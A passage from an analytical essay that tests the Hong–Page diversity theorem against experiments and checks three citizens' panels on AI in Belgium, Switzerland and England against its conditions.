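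Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024) dropped the assumption in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*. They simulated a network of 1,000 agents divided into classes, each with its own ranking of the possible answers. At each step, an agent copies the neighbour's answer it ranks highest, provided it ranks that answer above its own. Otherwise, it tries a small change to its own answer.

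On simple problems, every population eventually found its best answers, but the diverse ones took longer. On complex problems, the result depended on how many contacts the agents had. Agents who all shared one ranking did better with four contacts each on average, but a population with 20 different rankings did better with 40.

This seems encouraging for a public meeting, where people can hear from many others. But Baumann and colleagues score each agent's answer by that agent's own ranking and then average the scores, and the agents can end up with different answers. The model shows that people with different values can learn from each other, but a citizens' panel has to endorse a single text, and the model gives no reason to think its members will agree on a good one.

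More contact can also hurt a group, because members who share everything may settle too early on one decent answer. Reijula suggests in *Group problem solving* that a community of partly separate groups could keep its variety and still spread good solutions. Many mini-publics already do roughly this by alternating between small tables and the full room.

### Experiments with people

A direct test of Hong and Page's claim would measure people's ability at a task, form one team from the top scorers and another at random, and let each team improve a shared answer. In 2022, Reijula and Kuorikoski wrote that the most important evidence for the claim came from models, not controlled experiments.

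In *Swarm intelligence in humans*, Krause, James and colleagues asked visitors to a science museum to guess how many marbles were in a jar. According to the University of Bath's *Study finds that diversity can trump ability*, more than 2,000 people took part, and the average guess of random groups with more than 40 members was better than the best quarter of individual guesses. The same participants also tried an abstract statistical problem. Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) report in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* that the prediction that diversity beats ability failed on that problem.

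The marble result does not support the mechanism in the theorem, because nobody improved anyone else's guess. The high and low guesses cancelled out, which can happen with numbers but not with a paragraph about who must label AI-generated images.

Luan and colleagues simulated a different kind of task, in which group members look up clues and then vote between two options. When some clues were much better than others, members who knew which clues to check first easily beat even groups of 100 who checked clues in random order. Variety was most useful when the clues were about equally good, and a random-order group of five or more could then win.

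The kind of diversity matters too. The psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett used surveys and simulations to study crowds that make predictions and estimates. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* reports that demographically mixed crowds did little better than uniform ones. People of the same age, sex and background can still think quite differently. The finding is a problem for any argument that assumes demographic quotas satisfy the diversity condition, at least when the task is to estimate something.

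#### Working in sequence or alone

Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, tested a setup closer to the relay. They gave 48 people in Berlin a row of ten light bulbs, each either on or off. Each of the 1,024 patterns had a score, up to 1,000 points for the best. A participant could switch only three or six of the bulbs, changed one per round, saw the new score immediately and could undo the change.

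In the smooth version, the effect of each bulb depended on only one other bulb. In the rugged version, it depended on eight others, so there were many patterns that no single switch could improve. Each person played 128 puzzles, and the experimenters combined the results into groups of eight. In half the conditions, the group worked as a chain, with each person starting from the previous person's final pattern. In the other half, everyone started from the same pattern and worked alone, and the best of the eight results counted.

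On smooth problems, the chains scored about 199 points more than the independent groups (95% confidence interval 139 to 258), or about 0.7 standard deviations. Their lead was about 283 points when people could change only three bulbs and 114 when they could change six. This makes sense because a chain can combine the work of people who control different parts of the problem. On rugged problems, the independent groups scored about 100 points more (51 to 148), or 0.4 standard deviations. A chain has only one line of search and can get stuck, while eight people working alone reach different solutions.

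The participants also violated the capability condition. When a switch lowered the score, they undid it immediately about 89% of the time and continued from the worse pattern the other 11%. Continuing is sometimes a sensible risk because it can lead to a better pattern, but the last people in a chain could lose a good answer that others had found. Yahosseini and Moussaïd found that adding members to a chain could make the result worse for this reason, whereas in the theorem an extra member can never do harm.

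The experimenters also measured each group's diversity by how much its members differed in which bulbs they could switch. More diverse groups did better, but diversity explained only about 10% of the variation among independent groups and 1% among chains. Because the experimenters assigned the bulbs, this is a cleaner test of diversity than comparing naturally different people. But they did not select anyone for ability, so the experiment cannot show whether diversity beats ability.

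#### Recognising a better answer

A relay works only if the next person can tell that an answer is good. Amir, Amir and colleagues studied this in *The more the merrier?* (2018) with 296 people online, and repeated the experiment with 55 in a laboratory. Some participants had to draw a loop that visited every point in a network exactly once. Others had to find the winning move in Geography, a game in which two players take turns moving through a network without returning to any point, and the player left with no move loses.

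The hard versions of the two puzzles were about equally difficult, and fewer than one in five people solved either. Participants then saw a correct answer, a wrong answer and their own, and had to accept or reject each.

| People who had not solved the puzzle | Loop puzzle | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct answer | 88% | 36% |
| Rejected the wrong answer | 94% | 45% |

Anyone can check a loop by tracing it with a finger, but to check a move in Geography, they have to think through every reply the opponent could make and every reply to those.

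Amir and colleagues used these figures to simulate groups that choose by majority vote without discussion. On the loop puzzle, larger groups always did better. On Geography, performance peaked at 12 members and then fell. By then someone in the group had probably found the right move, and each additional member was more likely to help vote it down.

They also worked out when this happens. Suppose a share s of people can solve the problem and always judge other answers correctly, and the rest judge correctly with probability q. Very large groups do well only if

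s + (1 − s)q > 1/2.

If 17% of people can solve the problem, the rest must judge correctly at least 40% of the time. In Geography, they accepted the right answer only 36% of the time. The experiment did not allow discussion, which might have helped because a solver could have explained the move. As another remedy, Amir and colleagues suggest letting a large group propose answers and a group of experts choose among them.

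Groups of different language models can produce a wide range of answers, but *When Agents Disagree* (2026) finds that whether this variety helps depends on how well the system selects among them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) concerns open-ended creative work, where variety is valuable in itself and there is no single best answer to select. It wrongly cites Hong and Page as having shown that diverse groups win "even when members contribute independently". Hong and Page's groups win by building on each other's answers.

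### From puzzles to policy questions

Drafting a policy is much like the light-bulb task. A rule on labeling AI-generated images involves many choices, and the value of each depends on the others, so a draft can reach a point where no single change improves it. The experiment suggests that on rugged problems like this, people should work separately first and compare drafts later.

The biggest difference between the experiments and a real panel is the scoring. The light-bulb players saw each pattern's exact score after every switch, and they still kept a worse pattern about a tenth of the time. Panel members may not learn for years whether their labels led to fewer people being fooled or more, and by then the panel will have disbanded. They also have no agreed scale, since one member may accept more false labels in order to catch more fakes while another would not. This disagreement doesn't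 arise in experiments with a fixed number of points.

It is also unclear how much skill carries over from one political question to the next. Grim and colleagues mention the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades collecting political forecasts from experts and found little evidence that expertise made the forecasts more accurate. If the same is true of AI policy, it may resemble the random ring, where the best performers were mostly lucky. But Tetlock also found that people who drew on many ideas forecast measurably better than people who applied one big idea to everything, so some skill seems to carry over. Parts of AI policy, such as whether a watermark survives when someone crops an image, are also technical questions on which specialists have a clear advantage.

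Many policy questions resemble Geography more than the loop puzzle, because other people respond to the policy. To judge a labeling rule, a panel has to consider how people who make fakes will try to get around it, how platforms will react to that, and what the fakers will do next. One member may well have the right answer, but the others could still reject it, as most of Amir and colleagues' participants rejected the winning move when they saw it.

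## How to check a real exercise against the conditions

Landemore's case for choosing decision-makers by lot is an influential attempt to apply the Hong–Page theorem to politics. Much of the dispute over it is about whether real groups resemble the ones in the model. A reader can check this for any particular panel.

### Landemore's argument for a lottery

Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, starts from her claim that variety of thinking can matter more than individual ability. Larger groups usually have more variety, so ideally everyone would take part. But a whole country can't hold one discussion, so a smaller group has to stand in for it and should keep as much of the variety as possible.

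In her view, elections do this badly because people who run for office tend to resemble each other. Choosing members for the way they think could work better than a lottery, but only if the organisers knew which ways of thinking they would need. An assembly that sits for several years may face a war, a financial crisis and a terrorist attack, and nobody can tell beforehand who will have useful ideas about them. Adding economists to prepare for the financial crisis might also leave too few members who understand the problems of poor single mothers. She concludes that if average citizens are competent enough, it is best to choose members at random.

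This argument fits a parliament better than a panel on AI, because the organisers of a panel know its subject before they invite anyone. Landemore accepts that if people could predict an assembly's future problems accurately enough, they should generally include extra members with unusual perspectives. By that reasoning, the organisers of a panel on AI in hiring should seek out recruiters, rejected applicants and software testers. A lottery is still better only if the subject is too broad, or the useful differences between people too hard to identify, for anyone to choose the members well.

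Landemore also calls her argument "purely a priori" and leaves open whether real assemblies satisfy its assumptions.

### Objections and replies

The political scientist Paul Quirk objected that Landemore's main support is a set of computer experiments that favour diversity by design and reveal almost nothing about real political decisions. He also thought she compared idealised types, the many and the few, and ignored how well real procedures combine different kinds of information. A council of experts can commission research and change its methods, but an agent on Hong and Page's ring can use only its three numbers.

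Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, object that Landemore applies the result to subjects that have real experts. They compare the top agents on the random ring, who were mostly lucky, to wine judges. At a Californian competition, Robert Hodgson secretly served judges the same wine several times. Only about 10% rated it consistently in a given year, and they were no more consistent than the other judges the next year.

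Holman and colleagues do confirm part of Landemore's case, since the most varied group again did best on the random ring despite its weaker members. Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, goes further and argues that Hong and Page's results favour at least some non-democratic procedures over democracy. Holman and colleagues think their results support neither side without further evidence. They argue that an unrealistic model can still explain how diversity might help, but anyone who uses it to predict which group will do better has to show that its inputs and mechanism match the real case.

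Landemore has since conceded some of this. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, searched 2,662 works that cite Hong and Page's paper or Page's book, and found ten that rebuild the model or analyse its mathematics. All seven rebuilt simulations favoured random groups on the least predictable problems, but six of them come from two research teams, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. On more predictable problems, the advantage shifted towards experts and mixed groups. Landemore and Sakai conclude that ordinary citizens should decide by default where uncertainty is deep, experts where a problem is predictable, and a mixture of both in between.

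To sort real policies, they use an index of how often newspapers mention a policy area together with uncertainty. It puts health care at the unpredictable end and monetary policy at the predictable end. They admit that the index is crude. It may also measure the wrong thing, because it reflects how uncertain a subject seems to journalists, while the model depends on whether people who did well on one question will do well on the next.

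Landemore and Sakai also acknowledge that they did not examine whether the model describes real deliberation. They suggest that critics who demand this may misunderstand what idealised models are for. That is a fair defence of the model as an explanation, but it does not help someone decide whether to believe a panel's report.

### Four verdicts

No real group can meet the theorem's conditions in full, since a single member who sometimes makes an answer worse breaks one of them. But random groups still beat groups of the best individual performers on Hong and Page's ring, where the diversity condition failed, so a weaker version of each condition may be enough. The table lists these weaker versions.

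| Condition | Met if | Not met if |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Members agreed on what a good answer would achieve and could usually recognise a better one. | Members wanted incompatible things, or had no way to tell better proposals from worse ones. |
| Capability | Members understood the question well enough for the group to keep most good changes and drop most bad ones. | Tests, or errors in the final text, show that the group could not do this. |
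| Diversity | Members brought clearly different approaches to this question and used them. | Nearly everyone approached the question in the same way, from the start or after the briefing. |
| Pool size | Enough people, from a varied enough set of volunteers, worked together to include approaches that few people have. | People with important approaches stayed away, or the groups that did the work were too small to include them. |
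| Aggregation | Members could improve each other's proposals over several rounds. | Members only rated, ranked or counted proposals. |

A condition is *partly met* if it held for only some of the questions, members or stages. The verdict is *cannot be told* if the published record has no good evidence either way. For example, if the organiser never tested the members' knowledge, that is not evidence that they lacked it.

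Four good verdicts do not make up for one "not met", because each condition plays a role in the theorem that the others cannot fill. If a condition is only "partly met", the theorem applies only by analogy, and each additional "partly met" weakens the analogy.

### Shared standard

Besides a common ranking, Landemore assumes what she calls an oracle, meaning that the group can easily and accurately find out how good any proposal is. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* argues that this assumption underestimates how complex political problems are. It proposes a model without an oracle that still favours sortition over elections and rule by experts, and this model could support the case for a panel that fails the oracle condition.

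In practice, members may need to agree only on the aim and on most comparisons between proposals. In Landemore's bridge story, everybody wanted fewer muggings, and she says that different end goals would have harmed the effort. Discussion can sometimes produce a common aim. In an example she borrows, one person in a library wants the window open for fresh air and another wants it shut to avoid a draught. Once they ask how to make the room comfortable for both, they can open a window in the next room. She accepts that not every conflict can be solved this way.

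The wording of the question is the easiest evidence to check. "How can the city reduce the number of people its software wrongly flags for fraud?" has better and worse answers, while the answer to "Should artists be able to keep their work out of AI training?" depends much more on what people value.

Members who share an aim also need to be able to recognise progress towards it, which most participants could not do in Amir and colleagues' Geography puzzle. A report can help readers check this by describing what members used to compare proposals, such as results from a trial or from another city.

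### Capability

Landemore considers the fear that a lottery might pick terrible people. She calculates that if a quarter of the population were white supremacists and a lottery selected 50 representatives, the chance of a white supremacist majority would be only 0.0038%. But the theorem's condition applies to every member, and the chance that the lottery would select no white supremacists is less than one in a million. The practical question is therefore whether a group can stop its worst members from spoiling the result.

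In a passage that Romaniega quotes, Landemore writes that one more voice, "howsoever uninformed", will at most delay the end of a deliberation, because discussion filters out bad input. Romaniega replies that nobody can count on this filtering without first making sure that the members have enough ability.

Organisers often report that members felt well informed, but people can feel well informed and still be wrong. Testing members' knowledge before and after the briefing gives better, though still incomplete, evidence. Landemore argues that political quizzes measure competence poorly, because nobody has shown that people who fail them make worse choices. If she is right, a higher quiz score after a weekend of talks is also weak evidence that members have become better at choosing.

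The most useful evidence is how members dealt with the question itself. In the bridge story, somebody suggested electric lights, and a technician explained that a high-voltage system under the bridge made them difficult to install. Somebody then asked whether the same rules applied to solar lamps, and the rules didn't. A report that records a few episodes like this, in which members dropped or repaired a proposal for a good reason, is better evidence of capability than a satisfaction survey. Outside specialists can also check the final text for factual errors.

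### Diversity

A reader can check whether the group's members tackled the question in noticeably different ways. Nobody can confirm that the group could improve on every answer short of the best, because nobody knows all the possible answers.

Demographic quotas are only a proxy for diversity of thinking, which Landemore distinguishes from its causes, such as gender, and its symptoms, such as differences of opinion. In one of her examples, people guess the size of Milwaukee. People from Chicago tend to guess too high and people from smaller cities too low, because both start from the place they know. Quotas for age, sex and education would miss that difference. Landemore says that if organisers can't force people to take part, quotas "might be better than nothing".

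Quotas also aim at representative diversity, which differs from the kind in Hong and Page's model. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* separates the two and argues that confusing such concepts leads to unjustified conclusions. If 95% of a country thinks about AI in the same way, a panel that mirrors the country perfectly will have very little of the diversity the theorem needs.

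Briefing makes members more capable, but it can also reduce diversity further. Everyone reads the same booklet and hears the same speakers, and may come away with the same short list of options. If the police had written a briefing on the New Haven muggings, it might have compared patrol cars with undercover officers, and the residents might have spent their time choosing between them.

*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) indirectly supports this worry. In its simulations, networks whose members differed in knowledge did best in the long run when similar members stayed close together, because this preserved variety across the whole network. Networks whose members differed in ability did better when those members were mixed. Gomez and Lazer did not study briefings, but their result suggests that sharing all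 the information at once can have a drawback.

Organisers can limit the loss of variety by collecting members' ideas before the briefing, or by letting members call their own witnesses. A reader can compare the recommendations with the briefing booklet. If members proposed things that the booklet never mentioned, some of their variety survived. If every recommendation comes from the booklet, the briefing may have narrowed the group, or the booklet may have been good. A reader could tell which only from a record of what members thought beforehand.

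### Pool size

Landemore, following Page, says that a large initial pool helps make the random group more diverse than the group of the best problem solvers. Romaniega points out that this misreads the proof, which uses the large pool only to fill the second group with copies of the single best problem solver, something no real panel needs.

The effective pool consists of the people who accepted an invitation, though organisers tend to report how many invitations they sent. Suppose that one person in 20 has a useful approach to a problem. A random panel of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If people with that approach accept invitations half as often as everyone else, the chance falls to about 79%. Quotas for age and education won't correct this unless the approach is correlated with age or education.

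The group that drafts may also be much smaller than the panel, because members usually work at small tables. Even if everybody is equally willing to come, a table of eight has only about a 34% chance of including someone with the one-in-20 approach. The other tables can still benefit if members change seats or drafts move between tables. So a reader needs to know the acceptance rate, what the organisers know about the people who declined, the size of the tables, and how ideas moved between them.

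### Aggregation

Another of Landemore's examples shows why it matters how a group combines its ideas. Three members of the French parliament have to choose a city for a pilot programme, and each city has a value out of 10, given here in brackets. The first member suggests Marseille (7) because the programme needs a big city. The second replies that Paris (8) is better. The third says that Paris is expensive and a medium-sized city like Grenoble (9) would do just as well. This reminds the first of Caen (10), which everyone accepts. If each member had voted for the city they first thought of, Marseille, Paris and Grenoble would have received one vote each and Caen none.

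Real panels stop when their scheduled time runs out, even if someone could still improve the answer. A reasonable weaker condition is that the panel holds several rounds in which members can change proposals that others wrote. Relay and tournament both meet this condition. A final yes-or-no vote does no harm if members have already had these rounds of revision.

Successive drafts are the best evidence, especially if they show who changed what and why. The reader should also find out who wrote the final text. If staff merged 80 suggestions into 12 overnight, people outside the panel made the largest changes, and members needed a real chance to undo them.

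A unanimous vote doesn't improve any of the five verdicts. The theorem predicts unanimity when its conditions hold, but people also agree to avoid trouble. Landemore herself writes that disagreement is emotionally difficult, that it leads people to hide what they know and prefer, and that many would rather go along with the group. A unanimous vote is more informative if the ballot was secret and the report describes earlier objections and how the text changed to meet them.

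### An invented panel

Suppose a city wants to use a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. It invites 10,000 residents to join a panel, 240 volunteer, and a lottery with quotas for age, sex and education picks 40 of them. They meet over two weekends, at five fixed tables of eight, to discuss how to set up the chatbot so that fewer people miss out on money the city owes them.

The group partly meets the condition of a shared standard. All the members accept the aim, but some would give up part of it to protect applicants' privacy, and nobody has trial results showing which design would work.

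We cannot tell whether the members met the capability condition. In a survey, 93% of them said they understood the issues, but the organisers did not test them, and the report does not describe how they handled any particular claim.

The exercise meets the diversity condition. The organisers asked for ideas before they handed out the booklet, and the report prints the answers. A former benefits clerk wanted the chatbot to pass unclear cases to staff. A web designer wanted a simpler application form, so that fewer people would need to ask anything. A man who had lost his benefit because he missed a letter wanted the system to contact people first. None of these ideas was in the booklet, and all three appear among the final proposals.

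The exercise only partly meets the condition on pool size. Forty people is a reasonable number, but 2.4% of those invited volunteered, and people who struggle with forms may well have ignored the letter. Because the tables were fixed, 32 members never worked with the former clerk.

The aggregation condition is not met. After the discussions, each member wrote one proposal on a card. All 40 members scored every card, and the report lists the ten proposals with the highest average scores. Nobody could combine the clerk's idea with the web designer's or correct a mistake on someone else's card. At the end, the members approved the list 40 to 0 in a show of hands.

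The theorem therefore gives the city no reason to think these ten proposals are better than what its own benefits staff would have written. A third weekend for redrafting, with new tables, could have improved the verdicts on pool size and aggregation. A short test on the benefit rules and the chatbot's known errors would have given some evidence about the members' capability, whether or not they did well.

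## Citizens' panels on AI chosen by lot

Organisers in Belgium, French-speaking Switzerland and England have chosen panels on AI by lot and published accounts of what the members heard and recommended. The accounts don't include successive drafts of the recommendations, which would have been the best evidence, but they give enough detail to assess most of the conditions.

### Three panels and their recommendations

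Only the Belgian panel had a government sponsor. The federal foreign ministry commissioned it and hired three companies, Glassroots, Missions Publiques and VO Citizen, to run it. The 60 members had to say how they saw AI developing further in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. According to Petit and Oleart's *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), the panel was supposed to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029.

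The members met for six days and agreed on nine key messages, each with a few pages of explanation. They wanted the EU to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) as high risk under its AI Act. They wanted people involved throughout AI-assisted decisions, such as those on medical diagnoses and loans, and not only to approve the result. They also suggested an eco-label for AI systems.

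The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. The center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for it. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such panels, designed and ran the four days in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the 40 members chose five issues themselves and wrote proposals on each, some for policymakers and some for society at large. (The report mentions 20 proposals but lists 19.) The proposals include a new federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label to certify that a human made a piece of work.

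Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the People's Panel on AI in England during the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Mozilla Foundation and two academic bodies, not the government, funded it. The 11 members met on a two-hour video call and spent four days in London the following week. They watched recordings of the summit and went to the AI Fringe, a series of public events held that week.

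Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that the panel's members had to summarise what they had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations. Their seven recommendations included a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as well as governments and experts, and training for people whose work AI changes. They also wanted AI developers to be more open, for example by sharing the contents of a flight recorder for AI models when something went wrong.

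The table gives a verdict on each condition, using the weaker versions from the checklist.

| Condition | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Capability | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| Diversity | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Pool size | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Aggregation | Met | Partly met | Partly met |

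### Who the members were

| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Commercial database of 3 million residents | Federal Statistical Office | Opt-in list |
| People invited | 16,200 | 7,000 | – |
| Volunteers | 1,170 | 177 | Over 490 |
| Volunteers per 100 invited | 7.2 | 2.5 | – |
| Members chosen | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| Members who took part | 60 (three left early) | 40 | 11 |

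People in Belgium were nearly three times as likely to volunteer as people in Switzerland, although they had to give up six days instead of four. The Belgian organisers paid each member 320 euros, arranged child care and hotels, and let people register by phone or post, all of which may have helped. The Swiss letter asked people to fill in an online questionnaire about AI, and 734 of them (10.5%) did. The organisers think that short deadlines and the technical subject put others off. About a quarter of those who replied were willing and able to attend all four days.

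The Belgian quotas covered language, region, age, sex, economic situation, origin and the right to vote in European elections. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union reports that people in worse economic circumstances are much less inclined to join panels, so the organisers sent them half the letters. Even so, ten members had no more than a lower secondary education, when the target was about 13, and 28 had a higher education, when the target was about 25.

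The Swiss organisers used quotas for canton, sex, age, education and political orientation. Among everyone who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education and 11% placed themselves well to the right. The shares were 49% and 7% among the volunteers, and 38% and 8% in the final group. The draw therefore more than corrected the volunteers' skew in education but did little about their skew in politics. The figures can't measure how the people who replied differed from the 90% who didn't.

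The English panel started from a much more self-selected group. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) reports that the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for such panels, contacted an opt-in list of potential participants. The bulletin doesn't give the length of the list, but the response rate would reveal little about the general public anyway, because everyone on the list had already chosen to be there. About one in 40 of those who showed interest got a place.

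The organisers of the English panel balanced its membership by age, sex, ethnicity and the kind of area people lived in. Unlike the organisers of the other two panels, they also balanced it by how familiar people were with AI, which is probably more closely related to how people approach the subject than their age or region is.

Suppose again that one person in 20 has a useful approach, and that such people volunteer as readily as everyone else. A panel of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, a panel of 40 about 87%, and a panel of 11 about 43%. The Belgian members also rotated between subgroups, which gave unusual ideas a chance to spread, so their panel meets the pool-size condition. The Swiss panel split into five groups of about eight, each drafting proposals on a single issue. Members of other groups could comment only when the whole assembly met, so the panel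 partly meets the condition. The English panel does not meet it, because it was too small and was drawn from too select a list.

### What the members heard

The Belgian organisers left out the usual opening lecture because they thought that explaining what AI is and what problems it raises would frame everything that followed. Members began with the 15 demonstrations and their own reactions, and experts then answered their questions. The members also chose the subjects for the later weekends. This design should have helped to preserve the variety of views members arrived with.

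Petit and Oleart, who observed all three weekends, argue that the organisers framed the subject anyway. Members received a list of books and films that included a book by Microsoft's president and another by the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, largely from universities, consultancies and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. Two of the experts on the Belgian Presidency's list worked for Microsoft, as did one member of the committee that oversaw the panel.

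Petit and Oleart also describe two more direct interventions. A member pointed out that the war in Ukraine kept coming up in a session on defence, but Israel's use of AI against Palestinians did not. A moderator cut the member off, although the expert later returned to the point briefly. For the last weekend, the organisers changed their choice of speakers to "re-balance" what they saw as a high level of criticism of AI among the members.

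Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel served to build support for policies the EU already had, which they call citizenwashing. Their summary of the members' text is too harsh. They write that its economic ideas were mostly about attracting private investment and minimising taxes, with little attention to the environment. But the members also suggested a robot tax to pay for training and called a universal basic income a valid avenue, and one of their nine messages is about AI's ecological footprint. Press Club Brussels Europe stressed instead that the AI Act still did not fully reflect the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment, and the text partly supports both accounts.

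The message on deepfakes is the clearest break with the AI Act, but the speakers may have influenced that too. Petit and Oleart write that the experts at the first weekend were mostly positive about AI, with deepfakes as a notable exception. The members may still be right about deepfakes, but if a trade unionist had been among the speakers, they might have disagreed with the Act just as sharply on another subject.

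In Switzerland, the main speaker, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, was also one of the organisers. His opening talk covered open models and Swiss initiatives, among other topics, and he spoke again the next day. The members also heard from two national politicians and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The members later recommended lasting funding for AI research, and gave EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open model, as examples of where the money could go. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though people new to a subject can't easily notice what a speaker has left out.

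At least one Swiss idea probably came from the members themselves. They worried that people would become dependent on AI, so they proposed more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance. Nothing in the organisers' description of the talks suggests this idea. Most policy on dependence would try to change the product, whereas this proposal would give people something else to do. It looks like a small example of what Landemore meant to illustrate with the solar lamps.

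The English members, who included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners, named their concerns on the video call, before they had met any experts. At one session of the Fringe, they asked whether it was a mistake to start from the technology instead of from what is good for society. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, reports that they spent that evening in small groups, writing questions such as how people want to live, work and travel. Only the vaguest of their seven recommendations reflects these questions, calling for "inclusive collaboration" on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.

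All three panels had some variety and used part of it, so they partly meet the diversity condition. They also all recommended something their organisers already favoured. The Belgian government wanted AI to make European industry more competitive, and its panel asked for more investment in AI. The Swiss members named EPFL as a place to spend research money. Connected by Data campaigns for public involvement, and at least three of the English panel's seven recommendations were for this, including one to keep the panel itself going. The members may have been right each time. But if they would probably have made these recommendations regardless of merit, the recommendations are weak evidence that the ideas are good.

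### How the members wrote their recommendations

The Belgian members spent their second weekend rotating between subgroups and working out what was desirable and undesirable in each field. During the third weekend, experts criticised the results and the members revised them. On the last morning, everyone could propose comments and additions. In the afternoon, anyone who wished to could explain their reasons before the members voted on each message separately. Almost all the votes were in favour. The panel meets the aggregation condition because the members had several chances to improve what others had written.

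They didn't resolve every objection, though. The message on the environment proposes that polluters should pay. One member objected that it's hard to tell whether the polluter is the developer of an AI system or its user. Another asked why AI should pay for its energy use when other digital services don't. That is a good question, because one of the examples in the message is about online video, not AI. It describes a video with 14 billion views that supposedly used as much energy as all the households in Ghent do in a year. The organisers kept the example and printed the objections at the end of the report.

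The Swiss members revised their list of issues more thoroughly than their proposals. They ended the first weekend with eight clusters of issues, and during the second they merged some, set one aside as a separate theme, and kept five. Each of five groups then took one issue and wrote one or two objectives for it. The members drafted, debated and approved all their proposals on the final day. In the full assembly, they voted on which ones to keep and watched the wording change on a large screen. The panel partly meets the condition, because people could improve other groups' proposals but had only part of one day to do it.

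The daily bulletins from the English panel make it possible to follow one recommendation from the first worry to the final text.

- On 25 October, during the video call, members asked whether AI would affect work and who would have it.
- On 1 November, after sessions on the creative industries, they questioned whether more efficient scriptwriting would be worth the lost jobs.
- On 2 November, they attended a session on AI and the future of work and questioned four experts, one of them from an institute that studies the subject. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) also records a "postcard from the future" that they wrote that day, in which society has not forgotten people who lose their jobs to AI.
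- On 3 November, they recommended "a safe transition, with training", so that nobody is left behind. They added that a fund for retraining, with contributions from employers, could pay for it.

In nine days, the group's idea clearly improved, going from a worry to an aim and then to a proposal with a source of money. But the bulletins don't record who suggested the fund, whether it came from a speaker, or whether anyone asked how it would affect small employers, and they don't show that one member corrected another.

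The members also had just one morning to write all seven recommendations, which they presented at half past one. By the evening before, they had spent about six hours discussing AI, according to Connected by Data. Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the Fringe, published a collective report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2024). The report's chapter on the panel notes that the members did not agree on every point, but it doesn't describe the disagreements. The panel partly meets the aggregation condition, because its members built on earlier ideas but had little time to revise the text.

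### What the members understood

According to the organisers' accounts, all three groups came to feel better about AI. None of the accounts mentions a test of what members knew.

The Belgian members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Yet the text they approved on the last day lists a rise in unemployment and a threat to many professions among the risks. Perhaps they had decided that good policy could deal with these risks. The organisers take the figures as proof that panels transform their members, but the change could also have come from the speakers, whom the organisers had partly chosen to counter criticism of AI.

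The Belgian members gave a better sign of competence by recognising a limit to what they knew. They wrote that they had not reached a fully developed view on AI and the economic system, and they proposed a separate panel on it. Two members doubted that the group knew enough to include that message.

The Swiss text contains a mistake that a specialist would probably have caught. The members wanted their label to prove that a human had created a work, and suggested a tamper-proof digital signature for this, perhaps using a blockchain. Such a signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the signer wrote the text or had a chatbot write it. The label would need another kind of check, which the proposal doesn't mention. One mistake in 19 proposals isn't enough to conclude that the group lacked capability, but the members didn't correct this one during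 a day of debate and editing.

The English members learned about AI partly by using it. They also talked to scientists one to one about health, work, creativity and truth, in conversations timed to last 15 minutes. KCESP, the Cambridge centre that organised them, quotes a visitor who started out sceptical and talked through the timer twice. Members were surprised that ChatGPT had no information about events after January 2022. Tennison and Davies write that members became more hopeful once they understood such limits, because AI seemed less magical and more like a tool. But many chatbots now search the web, so part of what reassured the members no longer applies.

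On the third day, the panel's independent evaluator praised the energy and flexibility of the team and the members. This was praise for the process, given before the members had written any recommendations. A facilitator said afterwards that several members left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge harmful uses of AI. The members may well have learned a lot, but their confidence is poor evidence of it.

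All three panels therefore get the verdict "cannot be told" on capability. That alone means the Hong–Page theorem cannot support any of their recommendations, however well the panels did on the other conditions.

The English panel's influence is easier to trace, though influence wouldn't show that the members were right. Connected by Data (2024) claims that the panel was still influencing policy discussions four months later. In the meantime, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), two members opened a technology industry conference on digital ethics, others took part in events on AI in schools, and the group met online every month. The bulletin doesn't mention any change in policy.

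### Whether the members could compare proposals

The Swiss members came closest to having a shared standard because they wrote objectives before proposals. One objective was to guarantee support for people who lose their jobs to AI, so they could at least ask whether a levy on AI providers would help those people more than a change to unemployment insurance. They had no such standard when they chose their five issues, because nothing in their task determined whether copyright matters more than cybercrime.

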